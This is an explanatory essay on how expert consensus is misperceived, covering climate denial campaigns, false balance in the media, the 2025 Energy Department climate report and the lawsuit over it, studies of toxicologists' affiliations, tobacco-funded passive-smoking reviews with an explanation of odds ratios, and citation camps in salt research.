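Nearly all specialists who publish on climate change think humans are warming the planet, but most people have never seen a survey of them, and Americans have greatly underestimated how much scientists agree. *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025) cites a poll in which only 53% of Americans said most scientists think global warming is happening, and 25% said scientists disagree a lot about it.

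The paper attributes much of this misunderstanding to a campaign that fossil fuel companies started and the American conservative movement joined. A poll can't establish that the campaign was responsible, because people may also misjudge scientists' opinions when they aren't interested or dislike the conclusion. But researchers have measured several steps by which a few dissenters could look like half the field.

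### Who published the sceptical books

In *The organisation of denial*, Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) collected 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that deny the seriousness of environmental problems. Conservative think tanks had links to 130 of them (92%), usually as the publisher or through ties to the author. Most came out in the United States after 1992. Among conservative think tanks that worked on environmental issues, 90% promoted scepticism.

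The collection averages about four books a year, so these think tanks needed only a few dissenters, just as a protectionist think tank needs to hire only a few dissenting economists.

The link does not show that think tanks changed anyone's mind, because they may have sought out authors who were already sceptical. Jacques and colleagues also had no comparison group. Authors who take environmental problems seriously may often have ties to environmental charities, and without knowing what share do, we can't tell how unusual 92% is.

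Their collection also covers every kind of environmental problem. For *Climate Change Denial Books And Conservative Think Tanks* (2013), Dunlap and Jacques looked only at books that deny climate change. They traced about four in five of more than 100 such books to conservative think tanks, according to RenewEconomy's *Most climate denial books linked to conservative think tanks*. At least 90% of the books had not been peer reviewed. That distinguishes them from journal articles but not from other popular books, few of which are peer reviewed.

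### One scientist and one sceptic

A reporter who has quoted a climate scientist and wants an opposing view can call a think tank. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff measured how often newspapers gave both sides. They sampled 636 news articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, 6% covered only the human contribution, and 6% emphasised doubts about it.

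An evenly balanced article from 1989 misrepresented expert opinion less than one from 2002, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, did not report "a discernible human influence" on the climate until 1995.

In a 2007 follow-up, Maxwell Boykoff found that this kind of balance had largely disappeared from leading American newspapers by 2006. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) judged that about 90% of articles from 2005 to 2019 in newspapers from five countries accurately described the human contribution to climate change.

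In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (2019), Alexander Petersen, Emmanuel Vincent and Anthony Westerling searched about 100,000 media articles for the names of 386 prominent "contrarians" and 386 climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists overall, but only 1% more in mainstream outlets, so most of their extra visibility came from newer and more partisan websites.

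Petersen and colleagues' selection method probably explains much of the 49% gap in media coverage. They took the contrarians from three lists: speakers at Heartland Institute conferences, people who wrote a sceptical report, and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate policy. They chose the scientists by how often other researchers cited them. The contrarians' lists favour people with a public profile, so that group would probably have had more coverage even if journalists had no preference for contrarians.

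Critics, including the climatologist Judith Curry, who was on the list, also objected that it grouped published climate researchers with politicians and commentators. The study shows that a few hundred dissenters could be as visible in mainstream outlets as an equal number of the most cited scientists in the field. It doesn't show that contrarians received more coverage than scientists as a whole, because the media also quote thousands of scientists outside the 386.

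### Can readers correct for false balance?

A journalist could quote both sides and report how many experts support each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers given those numbers would still misjudge the consensus.

In one experiment, 402 American adults each read one of four statements about economics from the University of Chicago's panel of prominent economists. Everyone saw what percentage of the panel agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. A randomly chosen group also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, each labeled with the economist's position.

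The last two columns of the table, calculated from the panel's answers, give the chance that two randomly chosen economists hold the same position and the chance that one agrees with the statement and the other disagrees.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Same position | One on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
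| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% | 7% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% | 19% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% | 27% |

Readers who saw the two comments perceived less agreement about the carbon tax and taxi fares than readers who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the two statements on which economists were divided.

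Koehler measured perceived agreement in three ways. Readers rated it on a seven-point scale, estimated the chance that two random economists would share an opinion, and predicted how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement. The comments had a statistically significant effect on the first two measures but not on the third. Two opposing comments may therefore affect a reader's general impression of agreement more than their prediction of how many experts agree.

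One possible explanation is that readers forget how the quotations were chosen. Two economists picked at random would take opposite sides on the carbon tax only about 4% of the time, but a reader who sees two opposing quotations may treat them as typical. Readers may also divide the field into two sides and move towards the midpoint between them, or the conflict may make them less sure of everything. Koehler did not test these explanations against each other.

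He ran three similar experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and estimated its overall score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. In the third experiment, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films from 88.9 to 84.0 but barely changed the estimate for mediocre ones. In the first experiment, they lowered the estimate for well-reviewed films by less than two points.

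The excerpts had a much larger effect on participants' ratings of how much the critics agreed in general, lowering them by about one standard deviation. But the question was whether "the reviews" often disagreed, and these participants had just read ten pairs of reviews chosen because they disagreed, so some may have been describing those pairs rather than the critics as a whole. Koehler also excluded participants whose scores barely distinguished good films from mediocre ones, which could have hidden some of the effect he was looking for.

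Climate change arouses stronger loyalties than films or taxi fares do. People with strong opinions might dismiss the expert on the other side, which would weaken the effect, or favor the one who agrees with them. Northwestern University (2022) describes a study of climate coverage which found that false balance can make audiences doubt the scientific consensus. Other experiments have had mixed results. Koehler cites several in which balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers see more disagreement among experts. But he also cites a 2012 study in which opposing articles increased perceived uncertainty about one scientific controversy and reduced it for another.

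Telling people how many experts hold each view reduces the effect of false balance but doesn't remove it completely. In one of the vaccine experiments, the numbers worked better when shown beside a photograph of a scientist, or a group of scientists, from the majority.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

The oil company ExxonMobil employed climate scientists while publicly stressing how uncertain climate science was. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the scientists' projections, which came from internal documents and journal papers written between 1977 and 2003, with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on whether the comparison allowed for errors in the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed. The average projected warming was 0.2°C per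 decade, which was about right.

ExxonMobil's advertisements gave a different impression from its research. In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes reported that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* did so, while 81% expressed doubt. The 2024 review *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* lists ExxonMobil among several fossil fuel companies that spread doubt through trade associations and front organisations.

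ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It cited a 2019 ruling by a New York judge, who praised its staff's diligence and found that the state had not proved the company misled investors. But the judge stressed that he was deciding a securities fraud case, not one about climate change, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the advertisements misled the public.

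The company had a better answer to the 2017 study. Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert in content analysis whom ExxonMobil hired to review it, objected that Supran and Oreskes had classified the documents themselves and had combined Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Much of the early research was Exxon's, while the early advertisements were Mobil's, so part of the contrast between the research and the advertisements could reflect a difference between the two companies. Neither objection affects the accuracy of the projections. But that accuracy doesn't show that the scientists were certain of their projections at the time.

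An institution's stance can therefore differ from what its experts believe. An outsider who assumed that ExxonMobil's climate scientists shared its doubts would have been wrong. A survey might have found no difference between their beliefs and those of academics, even though ExxonMobil and the universities appeared to disagree.

### Five scientists for the Energy Department

In 2025 a US government department lent its authority to a small group of dissenters. Parenteau and Orford trace the idea to 2017 in *Pseudo-Science and Bad Law*, a legal commentary strongly critical of the project. The physicist Steven Koonin proposed that a "red team" of sceptics attack an official climate assessment and a "blue team" defend it. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took up the idea, and the Heartland Institute sent the agency a list of candidates, but the White House chief of staff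 stopped the plan.

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, revived it in March 2025, without a blue team. He personally recruited five authors, and Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a think tank that has opposed climate regulation, coordinated their work. This Climate Working Group consisted of Koonin, Judith Curry, the economist Ross McKitrick, and the two scientists who built a satellite record of global temperatures, John Christy and Roy Spencer. All except McKitrick had been on Heartland's list.

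The panelists were qualified. The Department of Energy (2025) noted that Christy had been a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report and that McKitrick had reviewed three later ones. But choosing climate experts at random would almost never produce this panel. In the American Meteorological Society survey, an unusually large 22% of publishing climate specialists did not say that warming was mostly human-caused. Even at that rate, five specialists chosen at random would all come from that minority about once in 1,900 draws (0.22⁵).

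The group also probably offered fewer than five independent opinions, because Christy and Spencer had worked together for decades at the same university. Appointing new advisers can change the official view without changing any expert's mind, as also happened when the government replaced a vaccine committee that June.

In its 141-page report, released on 29 July 2025, the group concluded that warming from carbon dioxide seems to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, that aggressive efforts to cut emissions may be misdirected, and that American policies would have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate. In the department's announcement, Wright said that climate change was real but not the greatest threat facing humanity.

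On the same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, which held that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding gave the agency its legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. The proposal cited the group's report at least 16 times.

### How other scientists replied

The Energy Department's own experts were among the first critics of its climate report. Waldman (2026) reports in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* that eight internal reviewers commented on a draft. One called it "misleading" to describe how carbon dioxide helps plants grow without mentioning its drawbacks, and another called the criticism of climate models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased)" judgement. As at ExxonMobil, some of the institution's scientists disagreed with the view it published.

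Fisher told the authors in an email that he expected them to reject most of the comments. McKitrick later said that the group had considered every comment carefully and revised the draft. But *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), on RealClimate, a blog that climate scientists run, says that the comments led only to trivial edits.

More than 85 outside scientists, including some whose work the report cited, published a 450-page rebuttal that accused the group of using evidence selectively and misleadingly. On 17 September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published their own review. They concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute and had grown stronger since 2009, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt* (2025).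 McKitrick had anticipated such criticism in one of the released emails, where he imagined the Academies calling the report "biased and incomplete".

A count of institutions would now show a tie, with one federal department on one side and one national academy on the other, but a count of authors would show five against more than 85. That ratio doesn't measure expert opinion, because Wright chose the five and the others volunteered, but it is much closer to the survey results than a tie is.

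### The members' defence and the court's ruling

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which both campaign for climate policy, sued the department. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires government advisory panels to work openly and have a "fairly balanced" membership. The department dissolved the group in early September 2025 and argued that this made the case moot.

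Curry told Waldman, in *Disbanded DOE climate group vows to continue work* (2025), that the department had "dropped the ball" on making the group official. She said the five would answer serious comments and revise the report outside the government. Koonin wrote that the report was entirely their own work and free from political influence. According to Parenteau and Orford, the authors had accepted the job only on condition that no official would edit the text.

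Spencer told Waldman that officials had asked the group to address science rather than policy, had not pressured it on its conclusions, and had kept it "in the dark" about how they would use the report. The last claim is hard to reconcile with emails disclosed in the lawsuit. In April 2025 Spencer wrote that he hoped the report would create enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the endangerment finding into question. Fisher told the authors that the EPA would wait for their work, and he sent them the relevant parts of the Clean Air Act.

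All five authors had publicly criticised mainstream climate science for years, so officials had little need to tell them what to conclude, and the emails don't show that anyone did. Even if the authors were entirely sincere, the department would have known roughly what they would write.

Spencer also argued that governments use IPCC reports in the same way. He is right that a report doesn't become wrong because a government uses it. But hundreds of scientists from many countries write the IPCC's assessments, and outside experts can review the drafts. The IPCC also involved sceptics, including Christy and McKitrick, while Wright's group had no member from the majority.

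On 17 September 2025, Judge William Young rejected the government's main defence, that the group merely exchanged facts or information and was therefore exempt from the law. He found that its report gave policy advice, but he refused the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction at that stage. On 30 January 2026, he ruled that the department had broken the law in setting up the group (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). The ruling did not address whether the group's advice was correct.

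The law requires balance but does not specify what a balanced climate panel would look like. Five sceptics and five mainstream scientists would be false balance, while a panel of ten that matched the surveys might contain no sceptics. A panel could avoid both problems by including one or two dissenters and reporting how many experts share their view, though Koehler's results suggest that some readers would still overestimate the disagreement among experts.

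### What became of the endangerment finding

The EPA finalized the repeal on 12 February 2026, less than two weeks after the ruling, and also abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. National Law Review's *In a Significant Step Towards Deregulation, EPA Repeals 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives the two main grounds. The agency now holds that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It also says that no available vehicle technology would meaningfully reduce the harm, because even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the global climate through 2100.

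Neither ground requires the EPA to show that greenhouse gases are harmless. The first is purely legal. The second resembles the working group's claim that American policy would have undetectably small effects. This second ground depends partly on a value judgement about what counts as "material", since the emissions of almost any one sector in one country look small next to the world's total.

Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, and a coalition including 24 states followed in March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), from Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of mainstream climate science, complained that by mid-August the court had still not scheduled arguments on the substance of the case. On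 5 October the court refused a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal during their challenge, so the repeal remains in force (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

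## Do health-risk experts tied to industry see less danger?

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. In surveys from the United States, Canada and Britain, those who worked in industry saw somewhat less danger in chemicals than those in universities. The gap was much larger among scientists who reviewed the evidence on passive smoking. Those with ties to the tobacco industry almost always found no harm.

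### Three surveys of toxicologists

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1993) put similar questions to the 490 members of the society's Canadian counterpart, and 150 replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) surveyed all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, and 312 replied.

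All three surveys asked about animal tests, which regulators rely on because they can't deliberately give people suspected carcinogens. One statement was that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. A more general statement was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table shows the share who agreed.

| Statement and country | Industry | Universities | Government |
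|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, US | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Same, Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Same, Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Animals reliably predict human reactions, Canada | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Same, Britain | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

On the cancer statement, the gap between experts in industry and at universities was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The American gap is probably too large to be chance. A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as Canada's about one time in nine, and one as large as Britain's about one time in six. All three gaps are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than the Canadian or British result alone.

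The employer gap was also smaller than the gap between toxicologists and the public. In Canada, 82% of the public agreed with the cancer statement, compared with 51% of toxicologists. In Britain, 93% of toxicologists thought chemicals had helped our health more than they had harmed it, so even those in universities were not very worried about them.

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the American survey, Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic call the difference an "affiliation bias". They found that industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general slightly more than their colleagues did, but trusted them less when a test found cancer. The British answers show the same pattern. Agreement among industry toxicologists fell from 52% on the general statement to 30% on the cancer statement, but barely changed among academics.

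Agreement also fell among British government toxicologists, from 50% to 35%, when the animal test had found cancer. They had no product to protect, so protecting an employer's product may not be the only reason for the drop. Toxicologists also have a scientific reason to trust cancer findings less. Laboratories often give animals very large doses, and 86% of the British respondents agreed that cancer tests overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses.

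The British toxicologists also rated 29 hazards. Academics were at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry employees to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, as we would expect if company scientists were defending their employers. But the gaps were equally large for alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company has little reason to care what its staff think of suntanning, so part of the gap may exist because academics see danger more readily in general.

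### Gender, worldview and employer

Women rated the risk higher than men did for 27 of the 29 hazards in the British survey. They made up 38% of respondents in universities, 33% in government and 23% in industry, so some of the gap in ratings between employers must come from their different shares of women.

Gender can't explain most of the gap between universities and industry, though. The share of women was 15 points higher at universities. If women were 25 points more likely than men to call a hazard a moderate or high risk, their higher share would add only 0.15 × 25, or about 4 points, to the gap. The gaps for alcohol, suntanning and prescription drugs were all above 15 points.

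Worldview was weakly related to perceived risk. In both the Canadian and British surveys, toxicologists who thought that people in authority tend to abuse their power, or that more equal treatment would solve many problems, gave higher risk ratings on average. The strongest of these correlations was 0.27, so answers to that question accounted for about 7% of the variation in the ratings.

The surveys also asked all respondents to judge the same evidence. They read a summary of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical, one each on male rats, female rats, male mice and female mice, and judged how strongly each study showed that the chemical caused cancer. The chemical was bromoethane, which an expert panel from the US National Toxicology Program had already assessed. Only eight people in each country gave the same four judgements as the panel.

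In Canada, women and people who saw a high risk in nuclear power were more likely to find strong evidence of cancer in the four studies. People who *disagreed* that those in authority abuse their power were also more likely to find strong evidence, although distrust of authority went with higher risk ratings elsewhere in the survey. Together with respondents' view of a second chemical, these factors explained about 16% of the variation. The researchers picked them from dozens of candidates using a sample of 150, so some of the links may be due to chance.

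Slovic and colleagues warn that toxicologists with different employers also differ in experience. The Canadian academics did more research and less risk assessment than the others, while industry toxicologists did more product testing and worked more with human subjects. A toxicologist who has seen many alarming animal results come to nothing may discount the next one, regardless of who employs her.

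### Employer, politics and scientific assumptions

Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, studied occupational health specialists amid a dispute over how the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration should identify and regulate carcinogens. Lynn found that the specialists' employers, politics and assumptions about risk were correlated. Specialists in industry tended to be more conservative than those in universities and government, and to prefer assumptions that make a substance look less dangerous.

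Estimates of cancer risk depend heavily on whether experts assume that a carcinogen has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. Suppose a daily dose of 100 units gives cancer to 10% of rats, and people are exposed to 0.1 units a day. If rats and people respond alike and risk falls in proportion to the dose, the human risk is 0.01%, or 100 cases in a million people. If there is instead a threshold at 1 unit, the risk is zero.

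The rat experiment can't show which assumption is right, because detecting a risk of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of animals. Experts therefore have to rely on theory and their prior beliefs. In the British survey, 32% of toxicologists thought that carcinogens that damage genes have a threshold, and 59% disagreed. 76% thought that other carcinogens have one.

Lynn's result has at least two possible explanations. Conservatives may be more willing to work for industry and also more sceptical of regulation, or people may adopt both the politics and the assumptions of their colleagues after they are hired.

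### Does the gap persist?

Most of this evidence is more than 30 years old. Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, which surveyed the Swiss public and European risk assessors. They asked about animal tests and newer tests that use cells or computer models. But they compared the public with the professionals and didn't compare professionals by employer, so we can't tell from their study whether the industry gap still exists.

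*What Toxicologists and Risk Assessors Think About Hormesis* (Jones, 2010) offers some evidence that experts tied to industry don't generally see less danger than other experts. Hormesis is the idea that a substance can have opposite effects at low and high doses, so a small dose of a poison may be good for you. If regulators accepted it, they might allow higher exposures to some chemicals, which would benefit manufacturers.

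Jones invited 9,500 members of two professional societies, and 1,463 responded. Half agreed that there was enough evidence to say hormesis occurs across a wide range of species and effects. Political views had little influence on their opinions, and employers had little influence except for government and pharmaceutical companies. Research experience mattered more, with 79% of those who had commonly observed hormesis in their own studies saying it was widespread.

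This may show experts learning from their own results, but people who believe in hormesis may also be quicker to see it in their data. Only 17% of those surveyed replied. Jones's doctoral supervisor, Edward Calabrese, was a leading proponent of hormesis, and this connection may have affected who replied.

### What toxicologists think of campaigners and companies

Toxicologists have also judged the organisations that publicly argue about chemicals. *Toxicologists’ Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) reports a survey by the Statistical Assessment Service (STATS), a research group at George Mason University. STATS emailed 3,562 members of the Society of Toxicology, and 937 answered every question.

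Most of those with an opinion said leading environmental groups overstate the risks of chemicals. Smaller majorities said industry groups understate them (57% for the American Chemistry Council and 60% for PhRMA, which represents drug companies). Many respondents didn't know the campaign groups well enough to judge, so the table shows the figures with and without those who answered "not sure".

| Organisation | Say it overstates risk, excluding "not sure" | Including "not sure" |
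|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace | 96% | 83% |
| Environmental Defense Fund | 85% | 61% |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | 79% | 48% |
| Environmental Working Group | 79% | 40% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 41% | 39% |

The claim that most toxicologists think the Environmental Working Group exaggerates is therefore true only of those who rated it, about half of the sample. On a scale from 1 (strongly understates risk) to 5 (strongly overstates it), with 3 meaning "accurate", the two industry groups averaged 2.3 and Greenpeace scored 4.5. Greenpeace's score was about twice as far from accurate as the industry groups' average.

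The Stuart Family Foundation paid for the survey. The report opens with a complaint that media coverage makes Americans think everyday chemicals are poisoning them, so its authors were not neutral. Their views may have affected which questions they asked, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 96%.

The mix of employers probably doesn't explain this either. STATS did not break the answers down by employer, but even if half of those who rated Greenpeace worked for industry and all of them said it exaggerates, 92% of the others would have to say so too for the total to reach 96%. The same calculation for the Environmental Working Group gives 58%, so its rating could depend much more on who was asked.

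Slight majorities of the toxicologists thought that pesticides (55%) and hormone-disrupting chemicals (53%) pose significant health risks, and 44% rated second-hand smoke as a high risk. These answers weaken the objection a campaigner could raise, that the other ratings only show that toxicologists as a profession are too relaxed.

### 106 reviews of passive smoking

Passive smoking gives a clearer test than most chemicals because many scientists reviewed much the same evidence. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero gathered 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 from two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers.

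Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review using a written protocol. They did not know who had written the reviews or what Barnes and Bero expected to find. The assessors and one of the researchers also classified each review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the author had received money from it or taken part in activities it sponsored.

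| Authors | Found passive smoking not harmful | Found it harmful | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| No known ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |
| All | 39 | 67 | 37% |

The affiliation gap is 80 points, as large as the gap between North and South after full sorting. Barnes and Bero found that a review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status did not predict its conclusion after controlling for the authors' ties.

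Readers often had no way of knowing about those ties. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, and very few of the reviews were systematic. A reviewer who doesn't follow a fixed procedure for finding and weighing studies has more freedom to reach the conclusion they prefer.

### Why an odds ratio of 88 does not mean "88 times more likely"

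The BMJ news item also told readers that a review by authors with industry ties was "88 times more likely" to find no harm. This is wrong, because the figure of 88 is an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't:

odds with industry ties = 29 / 2 = 14.5

odds without known ties = 10 / 65 = 0.154

odds ratio = 14.5 / 0.154 = 94

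Controlling for quality, topic, year and peer review lowers the odds ratio slightly, to 88.4. The outcome was about 7 times as likely (94% / 13%), which is a ratio of shares rather than odds.

The true ratio could not have been 88. Since 13% of the other reviews found no harm, the ratio would have been only 7.5 even if every industry review had found no harm.

The mistake is common because the two measures are almost equal for rare outcomes. If a disease affects 2 in 1,000 smokers and 1 in 1,000 non-smokers, smokers are twice as likely to get it, and the odds ratio is 2.002. The measures can differ widely when an outcome is common. Odds are the share of people with the outcome divided by the share without it, so they rise steeply as the first share approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

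This also makes the figure of 88 very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 16 to 477, largely because only two industry reviews found harm. If one more had, the unadjusted odds ratio would have been 61 instead of 94, and if one fewer had, it would have been 195. The ratio of the shares would have stayed close to 7 either way. Even an odds ratio of 16 would be a very strong association, so the imprecision doesn't undermine the basic finding.

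### How the industry found its scientists

The tobacco industry looked for scientists who already agreed with it, so its money may not have changed the reviewers' minds. In 1978 the polling firm Roper told the Tobacco Institute, the American industry's lobby group, that concern about passive smoking threatened the industry's survival, and recommended developing and publicising credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless.

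In a 1988 internal memo that courts later forced the companies to release, Sharon Boyse of British American Tobacco described how Philip Morris recruited consultants in Europe. Intermediaries asked scientists whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They collected CVs, removed obvious opponents of smoking, and sent the rest a pack of research papers, including some critical of passive smoking, asking for their honest opinion. Philip Morris contacted only those who wanted to continue.

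A scientist could go through this process without saying anything he didn't believe. The company relied on selection, much as the Energy Department did when it chose five known critics of mainstream climate science. The EEA, the European Union's environment agency, lists funding and publishing favourable research among the industry's main strategies, along with suppressing and criticising unfavourable research. Holman and Bruner modelled the first of these strategies, selective funding.

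There is also evidence that industry funders influence experts' conclusions. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of a review funded by Philip Morris with the version published in a medical journal. The first draft concluded that smoking during pregnancy and exposure to smoke after birth each increased the risk of sudden infant death. After company executives sent comments, the published review played down the danger of exposure after birth.

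The 80-point gap in Barnes and Bero's data mixes these two processes, which are hard to separate because Barnes and Bero counted an author as affiliated if he had taken part in an industry-sponsored activity, such as a symposium. If the organisers had invited him because he already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, his opinion caused the tie, not the reverse.

Ten reviews by authors with no known ties also found no harm. Some of those authors may have had ties that Barnes and Bero didn't discover. But a scientist could also have doubted the evidence in good faith, especially in the early 1980s, when there was less of it. Health researchers have split just as bitterly over questions in which no industry had a stake.

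Of the 75 reviews by authors with no known industry ties, 13% concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Adding the 31 industry reviews raised that share to 37%, which made a small minority position look like one side of an open debate to a reader who simply counted reviews. The effect on that reader was the same whether the industry had found authors who already held this view or had persuaded them of it.

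## What happened to apparent consensus when health experts split into camps?

Whether the research appears to support eating less salt depends on which papers are counted, as with the reviews of passive smoking. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises adults to consume less than 2 grams of sodium a day, or about 5 grams of salt, because sodium raises blood pressure and therefore the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Opponents of cutting salt across whole populations reply that very low sodium intake may be harmful too.

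In *Why do we think we know what we know?* (2016), Trinquart, Johns and Galea examined 269 reports published between 1978 and 2014 on whether sodium affects cardiovascular disease or death. Two of them classified each report by the conclusion in its abstract. They found that 54% supported the idea that reducing salt across a population improves health, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive. These shares differed by type of report.

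| Type of report | Support | Contradict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary studies | 27 | 34 | 7 |
| Systematic reviews | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Guidelines | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Comments, letters and other reviews | 106 | 51 | 19 |
| All | 146 | 88 | 35 |

More reports of primary studies contradicted the idea than supported it. The overall majority in favor came from comments, letters and informal reviews, which supported it by two to one. No guideline contradicted it. Guideline writers may have had good reasons for this, because they could also use trials that measured only blood pressure, which the collection left out, and because a simple count gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

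### How far apart were the two sides on salt?

To find out whether each side ignored the other, Trinquart and colleagues mapped the 2,156 citations among the reports. A raw count would have been misleading, because primary studies received 22 citations on average and comments only four. So they used a statistical model to predict whether one report would cite another, based on the type of report cited, the years between the two, the prominence of their journals, and whether the reports reached the same conclusion.

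According to Trinquart and colleagues, reports were "1.51 times more likely" to cite a report with a similar conclusion (95% interval 1.38 to 1.65). This is an odds ratio, like the figure of 88 for passive smoking, so the difference in likelihood is a little smaller. The model's baseline chance of a citation is 15%, and multiplying the odds by 1.51 raises it to 21%, or 1.4 times the baseline.

That preference is clear but moderate. Trinquart and colleagues write that the field appears to be "divided into two silos", yet authors often cited the other side. Some of those citations were probably critical, and some of the citations within each side were self-citations. Trinquart and colleagues had no uncontroversial topic for comparison, so we can't tell whether 1.51 is unusual. They suggest that others run the same analysis on subjects where scientists agree.

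Co-authorship looks more divided, with about five in six partnerships between authors who held the same position. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the study inferred authors' positions from the reports they had signed, and co-authors sign the same report.

The number of reports also exaggerates the number of independent opinions, because the most committed people wrote several each. A quarter of the authors wrote 75% of the contradictory reports, and 28% wrote 75% of the supportive ones. Authorship of the inconclusive reports was less concentrated, with 41% of authors writing 75% of them.

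### Ten reviews, 48 studies and little overlap

Systematic reviews use set rules for finding and choosing studies, which are supposed to prevent selective reading. The ten systematic reviews on salt together used 48 primary studies. If one review included a study, the chance that another also included it was only 27%. For randomized trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine, the chance was 15%.

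Reviews of salt reduction tended to include studies that matched their conclusions. Reviews that supported salt reduction had a 44% chance of including any given supportive study, compared with 23% for other reviews. Reviews that reached the opposite conclusion had a 42% chance of including any given contradictory study, compared with 14% for other reviews.

Reviewers may have chosen studies to suit their beliefs, but a reviewer with no opinion would also reach a conclusion that matched the studies her rules let in. Reviewers had legitimate reasons to use different rules, since the studies varied in whom they followed (patients with heart failure or the general population) and what they measured (deaths or strokes). Trinquart and colleagues think the disagreement goes beyond such differences and reflects uncertainty about what should count as evidence. To find out whether beliefs influenced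 the choice of studies, researchers would have to record each reviewer's opinion before the review began, as the organizers of the immigration experiment did with their teams.

### The commentaries split the same way

The journal invited leading scientists to comment on the analysis, and their replies divided along the same lines. In *The salt wars described but not explained*, salt researcher Bruce Neal accepts that the two sides publish and cite antagonistically. But he objects that Trinquart and colleagues did not assess the quality of the research, so their results can't show whether scientists have good reason to be uncertain. He points out that climate science also has vocal camps, though the evidence there is not evenly balanced.

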